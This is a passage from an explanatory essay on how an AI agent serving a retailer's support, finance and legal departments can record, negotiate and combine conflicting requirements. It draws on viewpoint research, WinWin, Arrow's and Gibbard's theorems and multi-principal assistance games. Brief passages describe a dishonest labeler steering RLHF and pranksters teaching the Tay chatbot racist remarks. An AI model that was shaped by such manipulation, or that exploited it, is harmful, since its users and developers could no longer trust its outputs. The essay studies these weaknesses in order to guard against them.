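The evidence on keeping conflicting accounts side by side is thin but mostly favorable. In *Restructuring Requirements Specifications for Managing Inconsistency and Change*, Russo, Nuseibeh and Kramer divided two International Space Station documents, 24 pages in all, by hand into linked viewpoints and found several inconsistencies. For one kind of failure in the main command computer, one section required the software to continue looking for faults and another required it to stop. NASA's own reviewers, using more formal methods, found some of the same problems and a few others. Russo and colleagues believe their approach was much cheaper. But their viewpoints were sections of a document, so the study offers little evidence about departments that want different things.

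*Do Viewpoints Lead to Better Conceptual Models?* (2005) compared the two approaches at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian charity that counsels children and parents by telephone and was planning internet services. Researchers interviewed 14 of its people, from the chief executive to counselors, producing about 140 pages of transcripts. Two graduate students used these to build a single i* model, while three others built separate models for different stakeholders and then tried to merge them. The second team reported a richer understanding of the charity but worked so slowly that it never finished the merged model. The students were also the researchers and judged their own understanding.

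Khatwani, Jin and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison in *Advancing viewpoint merging in requirements engineering*, using a university's digital archive and starting from 134 short statements of what users wanted. This time, both teams had software designed for i*, and experts on the archive judged the results. Separate viewpoints again led to a richer understanding, and the software saved time. The viewpoint models were also easier to trace back to their sources, but the traced requirements stayed isolated from one another, which made disagreements hard to analyze. Khatwani and colleagues therefore propose adding views centered on each conflict.

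Menzies and Waugh, in *On the practicality of viewpoint-based requirements engineering*, argue that managing conflicts between viewpoints is worthwhile only if moving from one to another brings some benefit. They compared viewpoints across a range of models and found no significant difference. This is a reason not to track every difference in wording, though comparing models doesn't measure what people learn by discussing them.

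### What it costs

Sommerville and Sawyer object that automatic checking needs specially trained staff and a structured notation, while the people who supply requirements only have time to write the way they usually do. A language model can read both departments' ordinary prose, which may reduce the need for special training and notation. But someone still has to write rules for which relationships should hold between the accounts, and no set of rules is complete. In the telephone example, Anne and Bob's rules don't cover what happens if a caller on hold hangs up while the other person is forwarding the call.

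Comparing accounts two at a time can also miss a conflict. Suppose the fraud team's own account says checks take three days. The company can meet support's deadline and follow finance's rule if checks are quick. If checks take three days, it can still meet the deadline by paying without waiting for them, or follow finance's rule by making customers wait. The accounts conflict only when all three are taken together. Nuseibeh and colleagues make the same point with logical formulas, and add that checking a large collection of statements all at once quickly becomes infeasible.

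The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from six pairs with four viewpoints to 66 with twelve. Nuseibeh, Kramer and Finkelstein (1994) acknowledge this problem of scale in *A Framework for Expressing the Relationships Between Multiple Views in Requirements Specification*. They report that Hewlett-Packard and Siemens tried the framework, but that nobody had yet tested it in a large industrial setting.

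Sommerville and Sawyer developed a lighter method that accepts any notation and concentrates on viewpoints whose subjects overlap. They suggested a limit of six viewpoints, but in trials on aerospace and railroad signaling projects, nobody wanted to work with more than four. With that limit, giving one viewpoint each to support, finance, legal and the warehouse would leave none for customers. The engineers found that viewpoints made requirements easier to read and showed where each requirement came from. But it was very hard to get people to start recording sources in organizations that had no habit of doing so.

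Keeping accounts separate also can't show whether anyone is sincere. Sommerville and Sawyer imagine bank staff who ask for automation they know is impossible, so that the project fails and they keep their jobs. An accurate record of the staff's viewpoint would include the request but not show why they made it.

### What an AI agent should remember

All this research concerns people who write specifications, so applying it to an AI agent's memory is an inference. An agent that works with a company for months can't easily reread every conversation before each decision, so it needs notes. After talking to support and finance, it might write, "The company wants fast refunds with suitable fraud checks." Both departments would accept this sentence, but it leaves out the $200 threshold, the three-day checks, the disagreement, and which department wants what. The agent couldn't recover those details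 from the summary, whereas if it kept the departments' claims separate, it could still summarize them later.

A memory modeled on ViewPoints would instead contain entries like these:

- **Head of support, March 3, for the department:** every refund goes out within a day.
- **Finance director, March 5, for the department:** nothing above $200 goes out until its fraud check ends.
- **Agent's inference from warehouse records, unconfirmed:** some parcels wait until Friday before staff enter them.
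- **Open conflict between the first two entries:** it arises when a check takes more than a day. Postponed until finance reports how long checks take.

The last entry matters because Khatwani and colleagues found that knowing the source of each claim doesn't make a disagreement easy to see. The agent should also keep the speaker's exact words and the question that prompted them, since a paraphrase can blur a claim even when it names the right person. Recording who said what has long been difficult, but it should be easier for an agent, which usually knows who sent each message and doesn't need to ask busy people to fill in a form.

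Staff can become more guarded when records name them, so the agent could store each person's role instead, or limit who may read the entry. A role can still identify someone if nobody else holds it, as with the only supervisor on the Friday shift.

An agent should attribute a secondhand claim to the person who made it. For example, if the head of support says that finance would accept a $300 threshold, the entry should name support as the source and record no position for finance until someone asks finance.

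## How do stakeholders who disagree reach an agreement?

If the agent takes support's idea of a $300 threshold to finance, it has started a negotiation between the two departments. The best-known negotiation method in requirements engineering is WinWin, which Barry Boehm's group at the University of Southern California developed in the 1990s. It is based on Boehm's Theory W, the claim that a project succeeds if and only if it makes winners of all its "success-critical" stakeholders.

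Boehm and Kitapci, in *The WinWin Approach*, concede that in most situations one side's gain tends to be the other's loss, but they think people can often avoid this by following the advice of *Getting to Yes*, a classic book on negotiation. The book tells negotiators to separate the people from the problem, look for the interests behind each position, invent options that benefit both sides, and judge those options by objective criteria. For example, support's position is "Pay within a day", and its interest is that customers trust the retailer's refunds.

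### WinWin in the refund case

The method has four kinds of record, which the parties create in order:

1. **Win conditions.** Each party states what it needs. Here these are support's one-day deadline, finance's fraud check on refunds above $200, and legal's recorded reason for each refusal.
2. **Issues.** A condition that everybody accepts becomes an agreement at once, as legal's probably would. When conditions clash, the parties record an issue. Here the issue is what to do with a refund above $200 whose check takes longer than a day.
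3. **Options.** The parties propose ways to settle the issue. Finance could start each check when the customer asks to return the goods. The company could send the customer a payment date on the first day, or promise to pay within a day after the check ends.
4. **Agreements.** The parties adopt one or more options and confirm that the result covers their win conditions, which they may have revised along the way. Support might accept all three options together and limit its one-day deadline to refunds that need no check.

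The negotiation is in equilibrium when the agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open. Support doesn't get its original deadline, which Boehm and Kitapci expect. They use "mutually satisfactory" to mean that people don't get everything they want but can be reasonably sure of getting what they agreed to. They also require people to state any conditions on their consent. If support accepts the later deadline only while checks take no more than three days, the agreement has to include that limit.

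If the parties can't settle an issue, they may agree to abandon the project, which is cheaper before anyone has built the system than afterward. But if they abandoned the redesign, large refunds would still wait for the fraud check. Finance could accept that, so it has less reason to compromise than support does.

### Did it work?

Most of the evidence comes from students. *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems* (Boehm, 2000) reports more than 100 negotiations with real clients at USC and Columbia University. At USC, teams of about five students designed digital library systems each fall, and some built them in the spring. Clients rated the designs between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5. Four of 15 teams failed the first design review in 1996–97, and none of 21 failed it in 1999–2000.

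These figures don't show how much the negotiations helped, because the course had no comparison group and its staff improved the tools and guidelines every year. Satisfied clients also didn't always use the applications. In the first three years, 17 USC teams built systems and their clients were satisfied with 16 applications, but only seven went into use, and some of the others went unused because circumstances changed.

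Negotiations over real library systems were also harder to repeat with similar results than negotiations over a hypothetical one. Egyed and Boehm found this in *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns*, which studied 23 three-person teams that negotiated over a hypothetical system in 1995 and 14 six-person teams that worked on real ones in 1996. The larger teams may partly explain the difference. Students also had less to lose than the retailer's departments, since a student who gives way to a librarian doesn't lose staff or budget.

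In *Software requirements negotiation* (1998), Boehm and Egyed found that most win conditions in the USC library projects weren't involved in any issue. An agent could confirm those in writing and hold meetings only for the rest. Boehm and Egyed also report that WinWin made people more cooperative and reduced friction.

There is little evidence from other groups. Shrikhande (2007), in *Model-based Analysis and Visualization of Conflicting Requirements in the Early Stages*, applied WinWin, i* diagrams and a third method to a negotiation that had ended months earlier, and concluded that the three work best together. Applying a method afterward can't show whether it would have changed the outcome. A later USC trial, *Finding Success in Rapid Collaborative Requirements Negotiation Using Wiki and Shaper*, covered 32 more student projects.

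Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and other organizations tried the WinWin software, but none kept using it. Boehm blames practical problems, such as its Unix server and lack of commercial support, as well as its strict rules. The software locked records during votes and rejected out-of-order entries, which made it too rigid for negotiation. Companies reportedly liked a commercial successor, EasyWinWin. But two decades later, Gambo and Taveter still saw too few success stories for the field's methods of resolving conflict, as they wrote in *A Pragmatic View on Resolving Conflicts in Goal-oriented Requirements Engineering*.

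### Putting numbers on preferences

WinWin leaves the parties to choose among the options by discussion. In and Olson, in *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference Analysis*, add four steps before the final agreement. The parties choose criteria, score each option on each criterion, decide how much weight each criterion deserves, and rank the options. They call the whole procedure MPARN. The value of option *j* to one stakeholder is

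V*ⱼ* = w₁s₁*ⱼ* + w₂s₂*ⱼ* + … + w*ₖ*s*ₖⱼ*

where *w* is the weight of a criterion, *s* is the option's score on it, and there are *k* criteria. Suppose the retailer uses two criteria, speed and protection from fraud. Support gives speed a weight of 0.8 and fraud protection 0.2, and finance does the reverse. To keep the example short, both departments accept the same scores for large refunds:

| Option | Speed | Fraud protection | Value to support | Value to finance |
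|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the check, as now | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Pay after a day, checked or not | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Start the check earlier | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The departments have different favorites, but an earlier check is finance's first choice and support's close second. In and Olson intend such results as a starting point for discussion.

The scores can also help the departments find the source of a disagreement. In MPARN, each stakeholder normally gives separate scores. An example from In and Olson concerns an online library of research reports. The user gives the most elaborate system 1.0 for functionality, and its designer gives it 0.25. These two could agree on how much functionality matters and still choose different systems. But the example is extrapolated from a hypothetical case, so it can't support the paper's claim that MPARN increases cooperation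 and trust. It is also unclear whether one department's 0.1 is worth as much as another's.

Many people find it hard to pick a number like 0.7 but easier to say which of two things matters more. In 1997 Joachim Karlsson and Kevin Ryan proposed ranking requirements by comparing them in pairs. Customers or users compare each pair by value, and developers compare them by cost, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (far more). The method uses the answers to calculate each requirement's percentage of the total value and the total cost.

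Suppose the comparisons show that hiring more people to do fraud checks is worth twice as much as starting checks earlier, which is worth twice as much as sending customers a payment date. The shares of value are then 57%, 29% and 14%. If each costs three times as much as the next, the shares of cost are 69%, 23% and 8%. Hiring has the most value but the lowest ratio of value to cost, about 0.8. The ratio is 1.2 for earlier checks and 1.9 for sending a payment date, so the retailer should probably start with the payment date.

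Twenty requirements need 190 pairwise comparisons of value and another 190 of cost. People's answers are often inconsistent, so the method also measures the inconsistency. It works best for requirements that compete for one budget. It doesn't resolve contradictions between requirements, because the retailer can't both pay a refund today and hold it until Thursday, however highly people rank each.

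### Agreement without consensus

Support could accept the later deadline and still believe that customers shouldn't have to wait. Peter Checkland, who developed soft systems methodology at Lancaster University from around 1970, called this kind of settlement an accommodation. People continue to disagree but find a change that they can all live with. He thought that consensus, in which people come to want the same thing, was rare.

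The methodology is for when people disagree about what the problem is. The analyst builds several simple models, each based on one view of what the activity is for. Refunds, for example, might be meant to keep customers' trust, limit losses, or leave a record that would stand up in court. The participants compare each model with what happens now and use the differences to look for changes that are desirable in principle and feasible in their organization's culture.

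An agent should record an accommodation differently from a consensus. The record "Support accepts a later deadline as long as checks take no more than three days" shows what the support team conceded and when it may object. "The company agrees that large refunds should wait" leaves out both, so an agent relying on it might lengthen the wait to five days and expect no complaint.

### Does negotiation find what the organization wants?

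One objection to all these methods is that they find only what the participants would accept. Boehm's group partly agrees. A paper reprinted in Boehm's report denies that a complete set of requirements is "waiting to be discovered" and holds that requirements emerge as people work together. On this view, the refund agreement is a decision the retailer has now made, with no earlier answer for it to match.

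That is a reasonable reply if the people negotiating have authority over everything they decide. But suppose support, finance and legal agree that warehouse staff will record every parcel on the day it arrives. Nobody from the warehouse was there to raise an issue, so none is open, the agreements cover every win condition, and the negotiation is in equilibrium. The set-aside parcels still wait until Friday. Equilibrium is easier to reach when fewer people attend, so it is poor evidence of what the organization wants.

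Boehm and Kitapci describe a pattern in which the developer and the customer agree on a cheap, sloppy product, leaving out the user, who loses. They argue that the winners usually lose too, because somebody has to build the product again. This deters people from making such a deal when the loser's problems come back to them, but it does little to protect customers who quietly shop elsewhere.

People can also consent because of power outside the meeting, as when a manager accepts a proposal to avoid offending the finance director. An agent could ask each department in private whether it would still accept the agreement if nobody else would know its answer. The agent should also ask who would have to do new work, and take the proposal to those people before calling it settled.

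### A language model as mediator

An AI system can act as a mediator. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Small groups discussed questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used those predictions to choose one. The members then criticized the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

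Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, who were other participants, 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the process. The researchers replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population.

A preference of 56% is a modest advantage over amateurs. The system didn't check facts, and its participants, unlike the retailer's departments, didn't have to live under the policies they endorsed. The departments might all approve of "we pay promptly while taking sensible care against fraud", which is close to what Perrow called an official goal. A system that picks statements by predicted approval could favor that sentence over a rule for what happens to a $250 refund on the second day.

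AI has since helped much larger groups, though with a simpler task. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for their city's future and voted on one another's. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used a language model to sort and summarize the results, which showed wide agreement on many ideas. But residents could approve each idea separately, without saying what they would give up to pay for it.

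### Negotiations with nobody in them

In both of these projects, people supplied the opinions and could reject what the system wrote. Some newer systems also simulate the parties to the disagreement. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave a short project description to five copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, and told each one to argue for a different concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness or responsibility. The copies wrote requirements, and a coordinator looked for conflicts among them. The copies then had up to three rounds of proposals and criticism to resolve those conflicts.

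In their best example, a self-driving car combines data from several sensors. The safety copy allowed 500 milliseconds for this, to leave time for thorough checks, and the efficiency copy allowed 30. The two copies agreed on a design that an engineer could use, with a fast path of at most 30 milliseconds for at least 99% of cases and a slower check that runs separately when something looks wrong.

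QUARE resolved only 25% of the conflicts it detected, while an earlier system called MARE resolved 66.7%. But QUARE detected 3.2 times as many, so it resolved about 80 conflicts for every 67 that MARE resolved. The 94.9% score for "semantic preservation" is more misleading. Cheng and colleagues present it as a measure of how well negotiation preserves stakeholders' intent, but it compares the final requirements with the system's own first drafts, and no stakeholder said whether either version was what they wanted. The score for the negotiation phase alone is 100% because that phase adds notes to the requirements without changing their wording.

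*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added formal argumentation to this design to explain why the system kept or dropped each requirement. The system treats each proposal, criticism and revision as an argument that can attack others. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

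In the car example, the program correctly accepts the final design. It also accepts the original 500-millisecond proposal, because it has rejected both the criticism of that proposal and the first revision, which also attacked it. A later stage merges the old proposal into the new one and keeps it as a record of the original intent. The same thing could happen to "every refund goes out within a day" after support had agreed to weaken it, so a proposal can be acceptable under these rules without being what the parties agreed on.

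Three raters gave the justifications for 21 requirements an average score of 4.32 out of 5 with argumentation and 3.07 without it. But with argumentation they saw the argument graph and its explanations, while without it they saw only a list of final requirements, so the gap mostly shows that some explanation is better than none. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another. The system could trace about 41% of its accepted requirements all the way back to the original proposal. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the negotiations represent real conflicts between stakeholders.

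### Is simulated agreement informative?

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, October 2026) gives reason to doubt that simulated parties change their positions for good reasons. If they did, their agreement might at least help predict what real parties would accept. The researchers prompted a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to play three roles in an outpatient clinic. One handled patient intake, one provided care and one scheduled appointments. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9.

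The researchers tested the roles with ten invented clinics under four conditions, including long waits and heavy overtime. They asked whether each role still gave more relative weight to its own main concern than the other two did. That made 12 comparisons, three roles under four conditions, before and after three rounds of revision:

| Procedure | Role difference clear | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
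| Before any exchange | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Simple averaging, with no model | 12 | 0 | 0 |

After the roles exchanged scores, the order of their scores often reversed, so that the intake role, for example, could rate waiting as less important than its colleagues did. Averaging preserved the direction of all 12 differences by construction, because it moved each score only part of the way toward the mean. The models' discussion therefore lost information that simple arithmetic would have kept, though this doesn't show that averages represent people well.

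The discussion didn't reliably produce agreement either. When the clinic faced heavy overtime, the roles' weights were about twice as far apart afterward as before. The models also responded less to the facts once the roles had exchanged arguments. Longer waits raised the importance they gave to waiting by 0.59 points before the discussion and by 0.19 points after the exchange. In the later rounds, about 96% of valid turns cited another role's argument, but only 9% of turns in the long-wait condition cited the waiting time.

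In a second test, larger models chose between plans for an emergency department. When the researchers reversed the order of the two plans, the 9-billion-parameter model made the same choice in only 19% to 26% of pairs, depending on the role, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so in 29% to 61%. All these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may answer more consistently. But Boresta and colleagues didn't compare any of the ratings with those of real patients or staff, so even consistent answers wouldn't have shown that the models represented them.

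The retailer's agent could still use a simulated finance director to prepare for a meeting. If the simulated director objects to a provisional credit, the agent can look for a safeguard before the meeting. But that objection is only the agent's guess. The real finance director may not mind the credit, and may object to something undocumented, such as a promise to the auditor.

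## Can a formula combine what stakeholders want?

The retailer's agent could also skip the meeting and ask support, finance and legal to score each possible refund policy. It would then add up the scores and adopt the policy with the highest total. In and Olson used a similar sum to combine one stakeholder's criteria, then left the stakeholders to negotiate. Here the sum covers all the stakeholders and determines the policy without negotiation.

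### The weighted sum

Yang and colleagues express the agent's task in one formula. Slightly simplified, it tells the agent to choose the action *a*, from a permitted set *F*, that makes this total as large as possible:

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

- *n* is the number of principals.
- *U*ᵢ(*a*) is the utility of the action to principal *i*, a number that measures how good the result is for them.
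- *w*ᵢ is that principal's weight, which is zero or more. It has to come from outside the formula.
- *F* leaves out any action that breaks a fixed rule, such as revealing a salary to somebody who has no right to see it.

Customers and warehouse staff aren't principals, so the sum has no term for them. Their interests count only if a principal considers them when scoring.

The usual argument for adding utilities is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out its assumptions. Each person's preferences, and the AI system's, must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which roughly means that they are complete and consistent even when outcomes are uncertain. Whenever everybody prefers one prospect to another, the system must prefer it too. Under these assumptions, the system's utility has to be a weighted sum of the people's utilities,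 with weights that don't depend on the outcome.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a neutral judge should imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people involved. The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about what is likely. That is doubtful here, since the finance team may expect a check to stop far more fraud than the support team expects.

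### Three refund policies

Suppose the departments score three policies from 0 to 10. Under policy A, the organization pays at once. Under B, it waits for the fraud check. Under C, it gives a provisional credit that becomes final when the check ends.

| Policy | Support | Finance | Legal | Total, equal weights | Total, finance counts double | Total, finance understates C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
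| A: pay at once | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| B: check first | 2 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| C: provisional credit | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 24 | 16 |

With equal weights, Policy C wins by one point. B overtakes C once finance counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others, so B wins if finance's weight doubles. Policy A would win only if support counted for more than three times as much.

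Doubling finance's weight has the same effect as letting finance score from 0 to 20, so the formula needs a common unit in which one point represents the same gain to finance as to support. There is no obvious way to find that unit. The agent could scale the scores so that each department's add up to 1, or so that each department's worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. B wins under the first method (1.147 to 1.139 for C) and C wins under the second (2.125 to 1.75 for B), though both methods seem fair.

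The last column shows what happens if finance lies. It values C at 5 but reports 2, which lowers C's total to 16. B then wins, so finance gets a policy it values at 10 instead of 5, and support gets one it values at 2 instead of 7.

Support can exaggerate too. If it gives C a 10 and B a 0, while finance gives C a 0 and B a 10, C wins by 17 to 16. The scores no longer show how much support or finance cares, so C, which had the highest total under honest scoring, wins again only because legal slightly prefers it.

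### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected this kind of addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) quotes his view that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. He asked instead what a group could do with rankings alone. His theorem, from 1951, applies to any finite group choosing among more than two options. No method of turning the members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

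- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
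- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.

Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose finance came to dislike provisional credits even more than immediate payment, because it would have to reverse thousands of them. It would then rank the policies B, A, C, while support ranks them A, C, B and legal ranks them C, B, A. Majorities would prefer C to B, B to A, and A to C, so every policy would lose to another.

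Arrow's theorem still allows some groups to avoid this problem. With the scores in the table, C beats both A and B by two votes to one. The policies run from fast to cautious in the order A, C, B, and each department likes a policy less the farther it is from its favorite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such "single-peaked" preferences, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the middle voter's favorite first.

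Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the weighted sum either, because the sum uses scores as well as rankings. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that scores avoid the impossibility only if they are comparable between people. So the weighted sum needs the common unit that was hard to find for the refund scores.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to have people grade each option with shared words such as "good" or "poor", then rank the options by median grade. This meets versions of Arrow's conditions restated for grades. It is less useful if finance and support mean different things by "good", because a similar impossibility applies when people's standards differ too widely.

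### What Gibbard proved

Even with a common unit, the agent would have to worry about false scores. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no rule of this kind can fully prevent strategic behavior. The theorem covers any "game form", a rule under which each person does something, such as filling in a ballot or a list of scores, and the outcome depends on what they all do. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides, gives the other two definitions it needs:

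- A game form is **straightforward** if every person, whatever their preferences, has a dominant strategy. This is an action that is at least as good for them as any other, no matter what everyone else does.
- A **dictator** is a person who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, no matter what everyone else does.

The theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, as long as chance plays no part in the outcome.

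Unlike Arrow's theorem, this one applies to formulas that use scores. The refund formula has three possible outcomes, and with equal weights no department can force its choice on the other two. So at least one department can have preferences that make the best scores for it to submit depend on how it expects the others to score.

Lying doesn't always work. If C had led B by more than five points, finance couldn't have changed the result, because it had already given B the maximum and could take at most five points from C. The departments may also not know one another's scores, or may be honest.

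Gibbard's theorem also allows for rules that rely on a known pattern in people's preferences. Suppose each department names the refund size above which it would require a fraud check, and the agent takes the middle answer. If support names $1,000, legal $300 and finance $200, the threshold is $300. Finance gains nothing by naming $0, because the middle answer is still $300, whereas it could have pulled an average down from $500 to about $433. The method works if each department has one preferred threshold and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. But it ignores how strongly departments care, and somebody still has to decide which of them get a vote.

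Adding chance to the formula is of limited help. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) analyzes rules that use rankings to set the probability of each option. If nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, and the rule never picks an option when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, then the rule amounts to drawing one person by lottery and adopting that person's favorite option. The retailer's agent could draw one department at random and adopt its favorite policy. No department would have a reason to lie, but the provisional credit would win only if the agent drew the legal department.

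The same problem affects how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest person can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, this person exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The paper also proves that if a method always makes honesty the best strategy for *k* people, it can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total.

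One method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. People still have a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each person makes more comparisons. This guarantee holds only if the system can vary each feature independently. The method gets close to the best total welfare only when there are many people, which is little assurance for a company with three departments.

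### Learning from costly work

Finance loses nothing by writing 2 instead of 5. An agent might get more honest information by watching what people do when their choices have consequences for them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied this idea in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*.

In an ordinary assistance game, an AI system acts for one person and learns what that person wants from their behavior. The two share a goal, so the person benefits from teaching the system well. In a multi-principal assistance game, the system serves several people and tries to maximize a combined measure, such as the sum of their utilities. Because these people may want different things, each may want to mislead the system. Fickinger and colleagues showed that Gibbard's theorem applies if the demonstrations matter little to the people giving them. Someone who wants to mislead the system can also use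 a computer to quickly find a demonstration that pushes a common learning method toward their favorite result.

A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, looks at cases where people's own work produces a large share of their rewards. They call such games "collegial". Each person chooses how to work so as to maximize

β × (value of their own work) + (expected value of what the system does)

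where β measures how much the work matters relative to the system's later action. The number of possible situations and actions is finite. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, and β is greater than *M*, then every mechanism is straightforward, including the weighted sum.

This is easiest to see when the person and the system each make one choice. A person who chooses a worse way to work loses at least one point, which counts as β, and can gain at most *M* from the system. If rewards aren't whole numbers, the condition becomes β > *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. The paper defines *M* as a limit on the reward for a single step, but for a task with many steps, the same reasoning requires a limit on the total reward.

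The retailer could let each department handle some refunds its own way for a month, at the department's expense, before the agent picks a policy. If finance checked $30 refunds just to look strict, it would have to pay for the checks. But on a scale from 0 to 10, the collegial condition requires the trial month to matter more than ten times as much to each department as the policy that follows. A policy that lasts for years will normally matter more than the trial, so the guarantee is least likely to hold for the most important decisions.

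Smaller personal consequences still reduce the incentive to vote tactically. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. If two of them choose different options and the third prefers the remaining one, the third can vote for it and create a three-way tie, or vote for one of the others' choices and make it win. When votes have no personal consequences, voting tactically can be beneficial in one-third of the possible patterns of preference. When each person also has to live with the option they vote for, and cares about that as much as the group's result, the share falls to one-ninth.

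Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. The researchers make the plausible but untested argument that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where they would have faced consequences for such remarks.

An agent that learns from people's work can also miss a compromise, even when they work honestly. Support would demonstrate A and finance would demonstrate B, and neither would show the agent that it finds C acceptable. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which two people value three options at 0.6, 0.4, 0 and at 0, 0.4, 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it in their own work. They suggest a system that rewards a person only for options they haven't chosen before, so that each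 person gradually reveals a full ranking, though not the scores behind it.

Work done before the agent arrived may be the best evidence of this kind, since nobody did it to influence the agent. But it reflects whatever the company rewarded at the time, as it did at the insurer whose staff overpaid claims. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers a person and an assistant who share a goal. Support and finance would need methods for people with different goals.

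### Roles, duties and offices

The formula treats the legal department's wish for recorded reasons as a preference. But the head of legal might find the records tedious and still have to insist on them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a role gives its holder reasons, obligations and permissions that they wouldn't otherwise have. The agent therefore has to determine whether a score reflects what the person likes or what their role requires.

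A weighted sum lets a large enough gain to some people make up for any loss to others. Suppose a policy D screens claims automatically, pays the good ones at once and refuses the rest without recording why. If support and finance each give it 10 and legal gives it 0, its total is 20 and it beats C. But if the law requires recorded reasons, the retailer can't adopt D, however much support and finance like it.

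Some decisions also belong to a single department. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a simulated company in which AI agents hold permanent roles. Each role looks after some of the business data and may propose only the kinds of decision on its list. All the roles see the same data, but the one responsible for the data that reveals a problem may lack the authority to fix it. At the retailer, support might be the first to notice a pattern of false claims, but only finance may delay payments.

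Sen proved in 1970 that such rights can clash with unanimous preferences. Suppose a company is deciding who, if anyone, will review suspicious claims, and each department decides whether its own staff will do it. Finance would most like support to do the reviews, but would rather do them itself than have none. Support would most like to have none, but would rather do them itself than have finance question its customers. If each department exercises its right, support declines and finance does the reviews, although both would have preferred support to do them.

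A weighted sum with positive weights would never choose that outcome, because it always favors what both departments prefer. The sum would therefore override one department's right. The departments might avoid this by negotiating. For example, finance could offer to pay for support's reviewers.

Defenders of the formula can reply that it can accommodate all of this. The agent can remove policy D from the permitted set. It can give finance all the weight on decisions about holding payments, or give an office a veto. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports some vetoes, such as letting copyright holders block a use of their work that most people want. More broadly, it proposes that AI systems follow norms for their particular roles, agreed on by the people affected, instead of maximizing combined preferences.

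This reply is largely correct, but the more an organization puts into the permitted set and the weights, the less the sum determines, and somebody has to supply both. Yang and colleagues fixed them in advance for their tests and left the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

Company records may not be enough to fill them in. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes an invented consumer goods company that uses an AI agent to pre-approve discounts. The agent follows the permissions in the company's software and correctly blocks a new regional director. But it has no way to discover that colleagues rely on someone else for these decisions who has no formal authority in the system.

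The departments can't easily settle the weights by voting either. Finance would want a weight above 1.2, support would want one below it, and both would have the same reasons to act strategically as before. LaCroix concludes that whose interests count is a question of governance, that institutions have to keep managing it, and that the people affected should be able to contest it.

If the agent chose the weights itself, it would be making a decision that belongs to someone else. It could instead tell whoever has authority over refunds that C wins when the departments count equally, and that B wins if finance counts for more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others. That person might ignore the weights and pick the policy they prefer, but everyone would know who had made the decision.

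## What happens when the goals change after they are written down?

Suppose that in April the person with authority over refunds chooses to give customers a provisional credit on the first day for refunds above $200, and that the retailer ships nothing bought with that credit until the fraud check ends. By September, four kinds of change could mean that this policy no longer meets the retailer's needs.

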